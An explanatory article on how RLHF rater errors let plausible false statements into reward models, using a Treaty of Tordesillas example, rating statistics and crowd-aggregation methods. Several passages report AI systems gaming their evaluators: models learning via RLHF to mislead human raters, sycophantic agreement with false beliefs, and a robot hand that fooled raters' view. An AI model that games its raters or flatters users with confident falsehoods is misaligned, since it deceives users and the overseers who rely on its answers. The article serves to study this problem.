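# Why human raters miss plausible false statements in AI answers

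## How people's ratings train a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. It can then produce both good and bad answers to the same question, so developers train it further. In part of this later training, people called raters read the model's answers and pick the better ones, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

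RLHF depends on raters being able to tell good answers from bad. Most people can judge tone or clarity, but facts are harder to judge, because a rater may not know the relevant fact and some false statements read exactly like true ones. When a rater prefers an answer because of a plausible falsehood, that preference enters the training data and looks like any other. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much of the untruth in language models comes from it.

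### A rating task in 2026

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, hires hundreds of contractors to read real users' conversations and rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Cox worked from leaked internal documents and real prompts.

According to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, contractors open a dashboard, choose an activity and read an anonymised prompt, sometimes with a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user. They sum up in one sentence what the user wants, then compare four answers from ChatGPT and note at least three elements that fit, or fail to fit, the behaviour OpenAI expects of the model. They score each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justify the choice in writing.

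Much of the expected behaviour concerns manner. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* lists less flattery, fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained language among the targets. ChatGPT may write that it found information, but it may not claim a chef's experience. The task seems to involve much less checking of facts. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that Lily's raters flag obvious mistakes but otherwise do not grade accuracy. It infers that at least one other team does so separately, which is a reasonable guess. Punto Informatico adds that raters pay closer attention to medical, legal and financial answers that cite no sources, which checks sourcing more than truth. A plausible falsehood is not an obvious mistake, so a rater could follow these instructions and still give one a 6.

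### The Treaty of Tordesillas

Suppose a user asks when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the newly found lands beyond Europe between them. Answer A correctly gives 1494 in one plain sentence. Answer B gives 1498, with no hedging, and adds a few lines about envoys haggling for months over where the dividing line should run. B reads as if its writer knows the period. The wrong date may also sound right to a rater who half remembers the age of exploration, because Vasco da Gama reached India in 1498.

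The treaty is a useful example because its answer is beyond dispute, but it makes the rater's job look easier than it often is. A search settles the treaty question in under a minute, and many claims can't be checked that quickly. A rater may have to judge whether a summary of a long contract leaves out the clause that matters, which means reading the contract, or whether two medicines are safe together for a patient with a particular kidney condition, which requires some knowledge of pharmacology.

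### From comparisons to a reward model

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe RLHF as collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model against that reward model.

Feedback collection starts with answers sampled from the language model. In the simplest version a rater sees two and picks one. Scores like Lily's carry more information, since four answers with four different scores yield six pairs, each with a winner and a loser. *HPS* (2025), a paper on preference training, writes its data in this paired form: one prompt and two answers, in the order in which the user ranked them. (OpenAI may well use Lily's scores in some other way.)

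Optimisation needs a judgement on every answer the model tries out, which is far more judgements than people could supply. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes the usual way to build one. The developer takes a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers and replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single score, r, for a given prompt and answer.

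A statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, links these scores to the raters' choices. In the presentation of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item has a hidden strength p, always positive, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, so that scores can take any value, turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

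The chance that a rater picks answer A depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two.

To fit the reward model, the developer penalises it for each pair of answers by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose B and the reward model scored A and B equally, the penalty is 0.69. The penalty falls to 0.13 if the model scored B two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scored A two points higher. Training lowers the total penalty by raising the scores of chosen answers and lowering those of rejected ones. If 70 out of 100 raters choose B, and nothing else constrains the scores, the best fit scores B higher than A by ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points. This calculation uses the raters' choices but not the actual year of the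 treaty.

The reward model learns only what the raters' choices reveal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states that the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the rater was using, on the kinds of answers in the data. The formula fits equally well whether raters chose by accuracy or by fluency, and the score tracks whichever they used. The scores also only rank answers against each other. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so no particular score marks an answer as correct.

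One mistaken vote for 1498 probably would not teach the reward model a wrong date, because a single comparison has very little effect in a large training set. The preference model in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, for example, learned from about 700,000 pairs. The features that answer B shares with other winning answers, such as a firm tone and extra detail, could matter more. If raters who don't know the facts keep choosing answers with those features, the reward model can lower its penalty by rewarding the features, and it will go on rewarding them on questions that no rater saw. This follows from how the model is fitted, but only experiments can show how large the effect is in practice.

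In the optimisation stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Casper and colleagues note that the objective can also include a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. No person needs to read the answers during this stage. If the reward model scores B above A, the update favours B, including its wrong date. Developers often repeat the whole cycle with fresh answers and ratings.

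### Truth, verdict and proxy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three meanings of "reward". R* is true correctness, which the developer wants. R^human is the verdict of an actual rater, typically one person with limited time. R^train is a learned proxy, usually a reward model, that predicts such verdicts quickly enough to use in training. In the treaty example, R* is higher for A. A rater with a knowledge gap may prefer B, and in that case a proxy that imitates this rater well will also score B higher.

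Even R* usually comes from people. Wen and colleagues say it is typically the joint verdict of several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to collect at scale. In one of their two test tasks, questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), three to five people with no time limit had decided which choice was correct, while the raters in the experiment got three minutes. Researchers call the verdict they treat as correct the gold label, and its accuracy depends on the people or tests that produced it.

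In their other task, on computer programs, Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they built a stand-in. Their raters in a pilot study had mostly judged a program by writing two or three simple tests for it. The stand-in roughly copied this habit by approving any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Its approvals correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and more closely than the programs' actual correctness did (0.49).

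Better engineering of the reward model closes the gap between proxy and verdict and leaves the gap between verdict and truth where it was. (It could even make matters slightly worse, if a clumsier proxy happened to miss some of the raters' bad habits.)

Only some training signals now come from human ratings. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists ordinary human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers as possible sources of preference labels. With AI feedback, another model chooses the better answer. A task verifier is a program that checks the result without a rater, for instance by running code against tests. An AI judge may still repeat human mistakes if its own training included human choices. People also still do a large part of the work. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited by Cox (2026) in *People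 Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed that it uses human review too, and that Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that people review some saved chats.

### Four reasons a rater may pass the wrong date

A rater who approves answer B may not know the treaty's date, or may have the wrong one in mind. Casper and colleagues list common misconceptions and false memories among the causes of bad ratings. They also describe an experiment in which raters could not see the information they needed. People judged flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and the hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for it. The images did not show depth, so concentrating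 harder would not have helped the raters. People who rate text are usually better off because they can look for the missing fact.

Raters may also miss a false statement because they didn't check it, even though they could have. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often pay raters per item, which rewards haste. (Lily's raters reportedly earn over $50 an hour, so that incentive should be weaker there.) One contractor who has worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or pick the worst answer on purpose. Others lost their jobs for having AI do the rating. These accounts come from a handful of anonymous people, so they don't show how common such conduct is. In the Bradley-Terry fit, purely random votes pull the estimated preference between A and B towards 50% without reversing the ranking, whereas deliberate votes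 for the worse answer pull the estimate towards that answer.

Some raters check an answer and still misjudge it. They may find a page that repeats the error, misread an accurate one, or not understand the material. Casper and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which human evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

Style is the remaining reason raters miss false statements. Wen and colleagues list assertive, flattering and long-winded answers among the flawed ones that raters tend to approve, and Casper and colleagues warn that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong. Style probably influences mainly raters who are already unsure. A historian who knows the date will not change her mind because answer B mentions envoys. But confident wording may also convince a rater that she doesn't need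 to check an answer, which makes the effect of style hard to separate from the failure to check.

All four produce the same entry in the training data, which records only that the rater preferred B to A. Written justifications like those Lily collects could sometimes tell them apart, since a rater who praises B for its detail reveals something about why they chose it. But the Bradley-Terry fit uses only the choice.

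## What raters do when they do not know the facts

A rater who doesn't know when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas still has to choose between 1494 and 1498. If such raters chose at random, ratings could still favour the true answer overall, even when many raters didn't know it. The damage is much worse if they tend to choose the false answer, and it grows with the strength of that tendency.

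### How much ignorance the signal can bear

Suppose a share k of raters know the fact and always choose the true answer. Each of the rest picks the false answer, which sounds more confident, with probability s. A randomly chosen rater then prefers the false answer with probability (1 − k)s.

If s is 0.5, this probability never rises above one half. Even when only one rater in ten knows the date, raters choose 1498 in 45% of the comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them still scores 1494 higher, though by a smaller margin. Ignorance weakens the signal in this case, but the developer can compensate by collecting more ratings.

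If s is higher than 0.5, the false answer wins most comparisons as soon as (1 − k)s exceeds one half, which happens when

k < 1 − 1/(2s).

If 70% of the raters who don't know the date prefer the wrong one (s = 0.7), the right date wins most comparisons only when more than 28.6% of all raters know it. If 30% know it, the wrong date wins 49% of comparisons. If 20% know it, the wrong date wins 56%, and the Bradley-Terry fit scores it ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24 points, higher than the right one. More ratings of the same kind would make the developer surer of the wrong ranking. The threshold is 17% for s = 0.6 and 44% for s = 0.9, and it reaches 50% if everyone who lacks the fact believes the same wrong thing.

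This illustration crudely assumes that raters either know a fact or don't, that those who know it never make mistakes, that nobody looks anything up, that everyone must choose an answer, and that the false answer is worded more confidently. In practice, a rater may know a fact only partly, such as being sure of the decade but not the year.

The assumption about confidence holds only for some pairs of answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that language models hedged, meaning they used wording that signals doubt, in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, but in even fewer of their right ones (11.1%). If hedging in the true and false answers of a pair were unrelated, only the false answer would be hedged in about 22% of pairs, and only the true answer in about 8%. A rater who did not know the facts but always chose the unhedged answer when just one was hedged would then do slightly better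 than chance. An answer can also sound assertive for reasons other than lacking hedges. Neither answer about the treaty contains a hedge, but the one that mentions the envoys still sounds more knowledgeable.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

The best-known experiment on this is Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). They collected 900 texts, mostly from four language models, that summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do something. One group of raters scored each text from 1 to 5 overall, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a factual error, an unreasonable refusal, repetition, or an inconsistency with the material in the request.

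Hosking and colleagues then used a Lasso regression to predict the overall scores from the error marks. It gives each kind of error a weight, which is the expected drop in score when that error is present, and sets the weight to zero if the error adds too little to the prediction. Six of the ten kinds kept a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less.

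The low weight for factual errors in the regression may reflect errors that raters missed rather than indifference to truth. People can't lower a rating for an error they haven't noticed, and the error marks in the regression also came from hired raters. If those raters missed many factual errors, many texts without a mark contained false statements, and the weight would come out too low even if everyone cared about facts.

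The second experiment suggests that they did miss many. Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new answers and secretly varied the tone. One hidden instruction told the model to respond in a cautious and uncertain way, and another told it to respond authoritatively, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic". Two more asked for simple or complex language. The raters saw only the answers. The authors themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error, to estimate how many errors there really were. After leaving out refusals, they found these rates of factual error:

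| Hidden instruction | Answers marked false by hired raters | Answers marked false by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The hired raters reported factual errors at a little over half the authors' rate in cautious answers and about one eleventh of it in assertive ones. They reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, although the authors found almost twice as many there as in the cautious ones. The pattern was similar for inconsistencies, where the raters' rate was 8.5% against the authors' 14.6% for cautious answers and 2.6% against 19.3% for assertive ones.

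The tone instructions also affected length. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. This may explain why the authors found fewer errors in them, but not why raters missed a larger share of the errors in assertive answers.

A third group of raters scored how assertive each answer was, and these scores correlated strongly (0.68) with the overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of this relationship is unclear. Assertive wording may make an answer seem better, or good answers may seem more assertive.

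I would expect some of the missed errors to come from haste, though the design can't separate haste from ignorance.

Hosking and colleagues told the raters who marked errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have looked up facts they did not know. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically took less than three minutes to read a request and two answers and look for every kind of error. Few can have searched for much in that time. Still, when the researchers slipped in answers to a different request, raters scored them below the other answer in over 97% of cases, so they were not simply clicking through.

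In the same test, raters also marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor general impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts, and a good impression could likewise lead raters to accept a confident falsehood.

The authors acted as the experts in this experiment and knew what they were testing, and they concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased. If they spread their 300 examples evenly, each tone had about 60, so the 24.6% is based on roughly fifteen false answers. The raters also scored answers instead of choosing between a true and a false version, so the results don't provide a value for s, but they do support the idea that assertiveness increases s.

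### Choosing between a correction and a convincing falsehood

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the model because its raters chose directly between truth and falsehood. For each of 266 misconceptions, raters saw a user state the false belief and compared two replies, one that corrected the user and explained why the belief was wrong, and one that agreed persuasively. Five raters judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. Sharma and colleagues told them not to check facts elsewhere, so failure to search can't explain their mistakes as it might in Hosking's experiment.

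The false replies were about as convincing as the researchers could make them. They told a language model to deceive people subtly, sampled 4,096 replies, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Raters still tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably for the more difficult misconceptions, so ignorance weakened the signal without reversing it overall. In the terms of the model, (1 − k)s was mostly below one half.

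Some raters who failed on the hardest items may have been partly right, because some of the claims labeled as misconceptions may be true. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability that Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true. The easiest group includes the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest includes the claims that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that the sun looks yellow from space. It is at least debatable whether the vegan claim is false, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be factual.

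The corrections also included explanations, which gave them an advantage. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the reward model used to train Claude 2. That reward model, trained partly on human choices, scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. Explained corrections usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions they still lost 45% of the time. The plain sentence giving 1494 is more like the bare correction, so it may also lose to a persuasive falsehood.

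People may also favour a falsehood because it agrees with the user. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data using 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a narrower effect in three preference datasets. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often where agreement was appropriate.

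For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers, then had 71 raters compare these imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 requests. Raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the larger imitation model scored 15, compared with 20 for the same model before the imitation training and 31 for ChatGPT. The training had mostly taught style. The share of answers that GPT-4 rated as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%.

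The 70% includes ties, and the raters never saw the Natural Questions items, so the figures don't show that people approved those errors. A copy might write a good packing list and still give the wrong winner of a football match. Gudibande and colleagues give a more worrying example, a well-organised answer about a machine-learning method that was wrong throughout. They argue that raters without expertise or much time can miss such errors, which is plausible, but their experiment didn't test this directly.

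### Lay people judging AI answers since 2025

The models in all three experiments are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, and people have had years to get used to chatbots, so more recent studies of lay judgement matter a good deal. Several of them are about medicine.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports an August 2025 study in which 115 people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, judged 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in children. The advice was accurate in ten conversations and inaccurate in five. For each conversation, participants said how far they agreed that the advice was accurate.

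| Inaccurate advice about | Called it accurate | Neutral | Called it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | 35.7% | 22.6% | 41.7% |
| Chest pain | 27.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% |
| Rash | 21.7% | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| Child with high fever | 17.4% | 11.3% | 71.3% |
| Heartburn | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.5% |

Overall, participants accepted the inaccurate advice in about 23% of judgements, rejected it in 58%, and were neutral in the rest. More people rejected it than accepted it in every case, though the split was close for the headache, where 46% of those who took a side accepted it. Participants also wrongly rejected about 14% of the accurate advice.

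Tone made little difference in this study, which counts against Hosking's finding. But participants tended to find the chatbot confident however it phrased its advice. If they barely noticed the tentative wording, the study is weak evidence about how people respond when they do notice it. The conversations also differed in content, everyone saw them in the same order, and Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was accurate without asking a clinician, so the percentages are a rough guide.

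*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested wording that people clearly noticed. The researchers added hedges to only the 36 turns where an AI partner was wrong. Ratings of its apparent confidence on those turns fell by 50 points, and people's acceptance of its wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. In another condition, the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, sometimes when it was right, and those hedges made correct statements seem less likely to be correct. People followed the wording whether or not it was a good guide. The task was collaboration rather than rating, but the result fits Hosking's better than Denecke and Gabarron's.

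*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that participants trusted highly accurate AI answers only slightly more than AI answers of low accuracy. The average trust scores were 4.26 and 4.06, compared with 3.85 for doctors' answers. Denecke and Gabarron, by contrast, found that inaccurate advice lowered trust by two points on a seven-point scale, possibly because they had asked an AI to write inaccurate advice on purpose. Such advice may be easier to catch than a mistake in an otherwise sensible answer.

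None of these participants were paid raters with training and written guidelines, so a developer's own contractors might do better. Still, the results suggest that the problem has persisted since 2023. They also suggest that s depends heavily on the subject and the particular error, so a single value for all questions would be misleading.

### Raters who know that they are unsure

One objection is that raters who don't know the answer could say so. The developer could then discard their votes, leaving only informed raters to decide between 1494 and 1498.

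Many rating forms give raters little room to say they do not know. Hosking's error markers had to answer yes or no for each kind of error. Sharma's raters only said which reply was better. Gudibande's raters could call two answers equal in quality, but that is different from saying they did not know which was better. A better form could ask raters how well they know the subject and let them answer that they are unsure.

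People seem to have a fair idea of what they don't know. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) asked people yes-or-no questions and had them estimate the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates averaged 70%, only about 4 points above their actual accuracy, and they gave nearly 35% of their answers a 50% chance. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, people chose the neutral option more often for inaccurate advice (about 19%) than for accurate advice (about 11%).

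Judging a fluent answer may be harder than judging one's own guess. Most of the ChatGPT users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) believed they could generally spot its mistakes, especially on familiar subjects. One said they could sometimes tell because "that was a weird way to say it". This method fails on plausible false statements because their wording isn't weird.

Whether an "unsure" option would help depends on why people choose the false answer. Among 100 raters in the example with s = 0.7, 20 know the treaty's date and 56 choose the false date, 1498. If the 80 who don't know the date are all unsure and lean towards the more confident answer, and half of them abstain, the other 40 cast 28 votes for 1498 and 12 for 1494. With the 20 informed votes, 1494 now wins by 32 to 28.

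But a shared misconception could also have produced the 56 votes. Suppose that 32 raters firmly believe the date is 1498, perhaps because they are thinking of Vasco da Gama, and that the other 48 guess, splitting evenly between the two dates. If all the guessers choose "unsure", 32 votes for 1498 remain against 20 for 1494, and the false answer's share rises from 56% to 62% because the evenly split guesses are gone. Raters who hold a misconception have no particular reason to choose "unsure". *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* found that when participants felt completely sure, they were about as overconfident as GPT-4o.

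## Why adding more raters does not catch the error

A developer who doesn't trust single ratings can show the same answers to several raters and take a majority vote. This works well against careless mistakes, since four attentive raters outvote one who clicked the wrong button. It works much less well against plausible falsehoods, because raters often have a shared gap, meaning that most of the raters a developer might ask lack the same fact.

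This problem also arises in RLHF when only one person judges each pair of answers. Fitting a reward model pools the choices of many raters across many similar answers, so it behaves much like a large vote.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than any one of its members. Suppose an odd number n of people answer a yes-or-no question and each is right with probability p. The majority is then right with probability

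P = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over every j above n/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly j of them are right. If p is above one half, P climbs towards 100% as n grows. If p is below one half, P sinks towards zero.

| Chance that one rater is right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 25 right | Majority of 101 right |
|---|---|---|---|
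| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 44% | 39% | 27% | 11% |

The bottom row is the treaty example, in which a randomly chosen rater prefers 1498 56% of the time. Five such raters choose 1498 by majority 61% of the time, and 101 do so 89% of the time. Here voting gives the developer worse data than single ratings would.

Condorcet's result holds only if each voter does better than chance on the question and the voters' errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Independence is the easier condition to misjudge. Raters who work alone and never see each other's answers can still make correlated errors because they share the same misconception.

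The two conditions are closely connected. A pool of raters might be right 75% of the time on average. If every item is equally hard for them, each rater has a 75% chance of being right on each item, and voting improves accuracy on all of them. But the same average could come from raters who are nearly always right on three quarters of the items and nearly always wrong on the rest. Then almost all of them miss the same items, and five hundred votes per item are about as accurate as one. A developer who knows only the average can't tell which kind of pool they have.

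### Five ratings of the same sentence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) collected repeated ratings of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Repeated ratings make it possible to compare votes with single judgements. The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, an online panel for research studies, and selected them for general competence rather than skill at checking facts.

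The raters saw each sentence within its full answer and could research it on the web. They marked it as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, and the analysis counted the last three as inaccurate. Raters first had to pass a short quiz about the task. Jain and colleagues paid them by the hour and asked them to put care ahead of quantity, so they had little reason to rush. For the gold labels, three people from a separate pool with fact-checking training judged each sentence, and the majority verdict became the label.

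Single ratings matched the gold label 75.1% of the time. The study gathered an average of 5.3 ratings per sentence, and taking the majority raised accuracy to 80.6%. By Condorcet's formula, a majority vote of five independent raters, each 75.1% accurate, would be right about 90% of the time, and even three would reach about 84%.

Errors that cluster on the same items would produce such a shortfall. Suppose raters have a 90% chance of being right on 80% of the sentences and a 15.5% chance on the other 20%. Their average accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 15.5%, or 75.1%, the same as in the study. The majority of five raters would be right on about 99% of the sentences in the large group but wrong on about 97% of those in the small group, for an overall accuracy of about 80%. With a thousand raters per sentence, majority accuracy would still be about 80%.

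Many other mixtures fit the same two numbers, including a smooth range from easy to hard sentences. Some direct evidence suggests that difficulty varied. The human majority was right 71.3% of the time on the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker built for the study was least confident. This implies that it was right about 82% of the time on the rest. The difference is modest, and it doesn't show that raters did worse than chance on any particular group of sentences.

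Shared gaps probably don't explain all of the shortfall. The number of ratings varied from sentence to sentence, and Jain and colleagues counted ties as "inaccurate". Four independent raters who were each right 75.1% of the time would tie on about a fifth of sentences, and every tie on a true sentence would count as an error, so the realistic benchmark may be several points below 90%. Majority accuracy in this first round of ratings is also given as 80.6% in the main text but 84.7% in an appendix. With the higher figure, a two-group mixture needs only about one sentence in eight to be one that raters are more likely to get wrong than right. If the benchmark is also lower, the remaining shortfall is small.

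Mistakes in the gold labels can also make the crowd look worse or better than it is. If the three trained raters were wrong about a sentence and the Prolific raters were right, the sentence looks like one that the crowd persistently misjudges. If both groups believed the same falsehood, the study counts the crowd as correct and misses the error. Jain and colleagues checked some of the gold labels and found them very accurate, so the first kind of mistake is unlikely to explain a fifth of the items. But their check could have missed falsehoods that they also believed.

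The accuracy figures also combine two kinds of error, approving false sentences and rejecting true ones. A rater who found no source for a true sentence might call it "unsupported" and be marked wrong. Jain and colleagues don't report how many of the sentences were true, so readers can't calculate the false positive rate, the number that matters most for plausible falsehoods.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

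Developers often measure how much raters agree, because they can do so without knowing the right answers. Low agreement reveals problems such as vague instructions or careless work, but high agreement is harder to interpret.

In the two-group mixture, a pair of raters would agree on 82% of the easy sentences, nearly always because both are right, and on 74% of the sentences that most people get wrong. Suppose the developer collects five ratings per sentence and keeps only the sentences on which at least four raters agree. This rule discards about 10% of the data and raises the accuracy of the rest from 80% to 82%. It mostly removes sentences that divide raters, and raters who share a gap in their knowledge usually give the same rating.

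Training methods that give contested comparisons less influence have the same problem. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that common methods treat pairs on which raters strongly disagree exactly like pairs on which they are unanimous. This criticism is fair when the disagreement reflects taste or ambiguity. But when raters share a gap in their knowledge, trusting unanimous pairs more is a mistake. If every rater prefers the wrong answer, 1498, these methods treat the pair as some of the best data in the set.

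A developer who judges raters by how often they agree with colleagues can make the problem worse. A historian who keeps choosing 1494 would show up as an outlier, and the developer might retrain or dismiss the only rater who knew the right answer.

Some of the gaps that raters share are popular misconceptions like those Sharma and colleagues collected. Others come from schooling and language. People who went to school in Portugal or Brazil may well have learned about the Treaty of Tordesillas, while many of those educated in English have barely heard of it, so raters recruited in one country can miss what raters in a neighbouring country know. Recruiting more widely helps with these local gaps, but it won't help much with the interaction between two uncommon medicines, which hardly anyone in any country knows.

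Searching the web fills many gaps in raters' knowledge, but it can also lead them to make the same mistake. Raters who type similar queries see similar results, so if the top page gives the wrong year, they will each copy it independently. Rating instructions can also cause shared errors. Jain and colleagues told raters to treat a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it. This rule is sensible for most claims, but there may be no page that contradicts an invented detail about an obscure event, in which case every conscientious rater would approve it.

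### Weighting raters by their record

A simple majority vote gives the historian and the guesser equal weight. If the developer knew how reliable each rater was, it could give the historian's vote more weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's reliability from the votes alone.

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
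2. For each rater, work out how often they said "true" when the provisional answer was true, and how often they said "true" when it was false.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is true. A vote from a rater who rarely errs now shifts the probability a lot, and a vote from someone who answers at random hardly shifts it.
4. Repeat the last two steps with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

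The procedure can overturn a majority. Suppose it estimates that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, on both true and false items. The first rater says "false" and the other two say "true". If both verdicts were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "false" are (0.9/0.1) to (0.6/0.4)², or 9 to 2.25, which makes "false" 80% likely.

Dawid and Skene's method can recover a fact that only a minority of raters know, provided those raters stand out as reliable on other items. But its estimates of reliability start from the majority verdict, so a misconception shared by most raters can distort them. For example, ten raters might judge a hundred statements. Two of them know every answer, while the other eight know eighty and hold the same misconception about each of the remaining twenty. The majority verdict is wrong on those twenty, so the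 method estimates that the two experts are 80% accurate and the other eight are perfect, and each further round reinforces this mistake.

An overall reliability score also doesn't show which subjects a rater knows. A rater who knows the Age of Exploration thoroughly but guesses about chemistry gets a middling score, so the developer can't tell which of their ratings to trust. Estimating reliability separately for each subject would help if the developer had enough ratings in each.

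*RE-PO* (2025) applies the same idea to preference training. It estimates how reliable each rater is and how likely each preference label is to be correct, and it gives doubtful labels less weight as it trains the language model. Where the doubt comes from disagreement among raters, wrong labels caused by a misconception that nearly all of them share would lose little weight.

### Letting the model judge its teachers

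Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate raters' reliability while they train the model, instead of settling on one verdict per item beforehand. Their formula gives the probability that rater i chooses label y for question Q:

P(y) = β_i × P_model(y | Q) + (1 − β_i)/K.

K is the number of possible labels, and β_i, between 0 and 1, measures rater i's expertise. A rater answers as the model would when β = 1 and picks at random when β = 0. Training adjusts the model and all the β values together to maximize the probability of the observed labels.

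A rater's expertise, β, determines how strongly each of their labels affects the model. Suppose there are four options and the model currently gives one of them a probability of 20%. By the formula, a label for that option from a rater with β = 0.9 pushes its probability up about eleven times as strongly as the same label from a rater with β = 0.1.

Ghiasvand and colleagues compared REALM with majority voting and with the Dawid-Skene method. One test used crowd workers' verdicts on whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. From a large pool, the researchers took the 150 workers who agreed least with the gold labels and the 150 who agreed most. A model trained on majority votes reached 84.9% accuracy. Taking into account who gave each label raised accuracy to 91.6% with Dawid-Skene and 93.5% with REALM.

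In a harder simulation, one rater was right 90% of the time and two others only 10% of the time, and all three answered every four-option science question. The model trained on majority votes scored 43.0%. With Dawid-Skene, it scored 19.4%, below random guessing, because the two poor raters pulled the estimates towards a false consensus. With REALM, it scored 56.6%, so it still learned something from the good rater.

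This result is encouraging, but the simulated raters differ from people who share a gap in their knowledge. In the main simulations, the poor raters' errors fell at random among the wrong options, so these raters often contradicted each other and gave the model no consistent falsehood to learn. In another test, errors clustered on the option listed next to the right one, so the poor raters tended to make the same mistake. REALM still beat ordinary training, which ignores who gave each label. But the mistake in that test was arbitrary, whereas a real misconception is likely to appear in the text the language model first learned from, and the model may then be as prone to it as the raters are. In that case, REALM would presumably raise the β of raters who share it.

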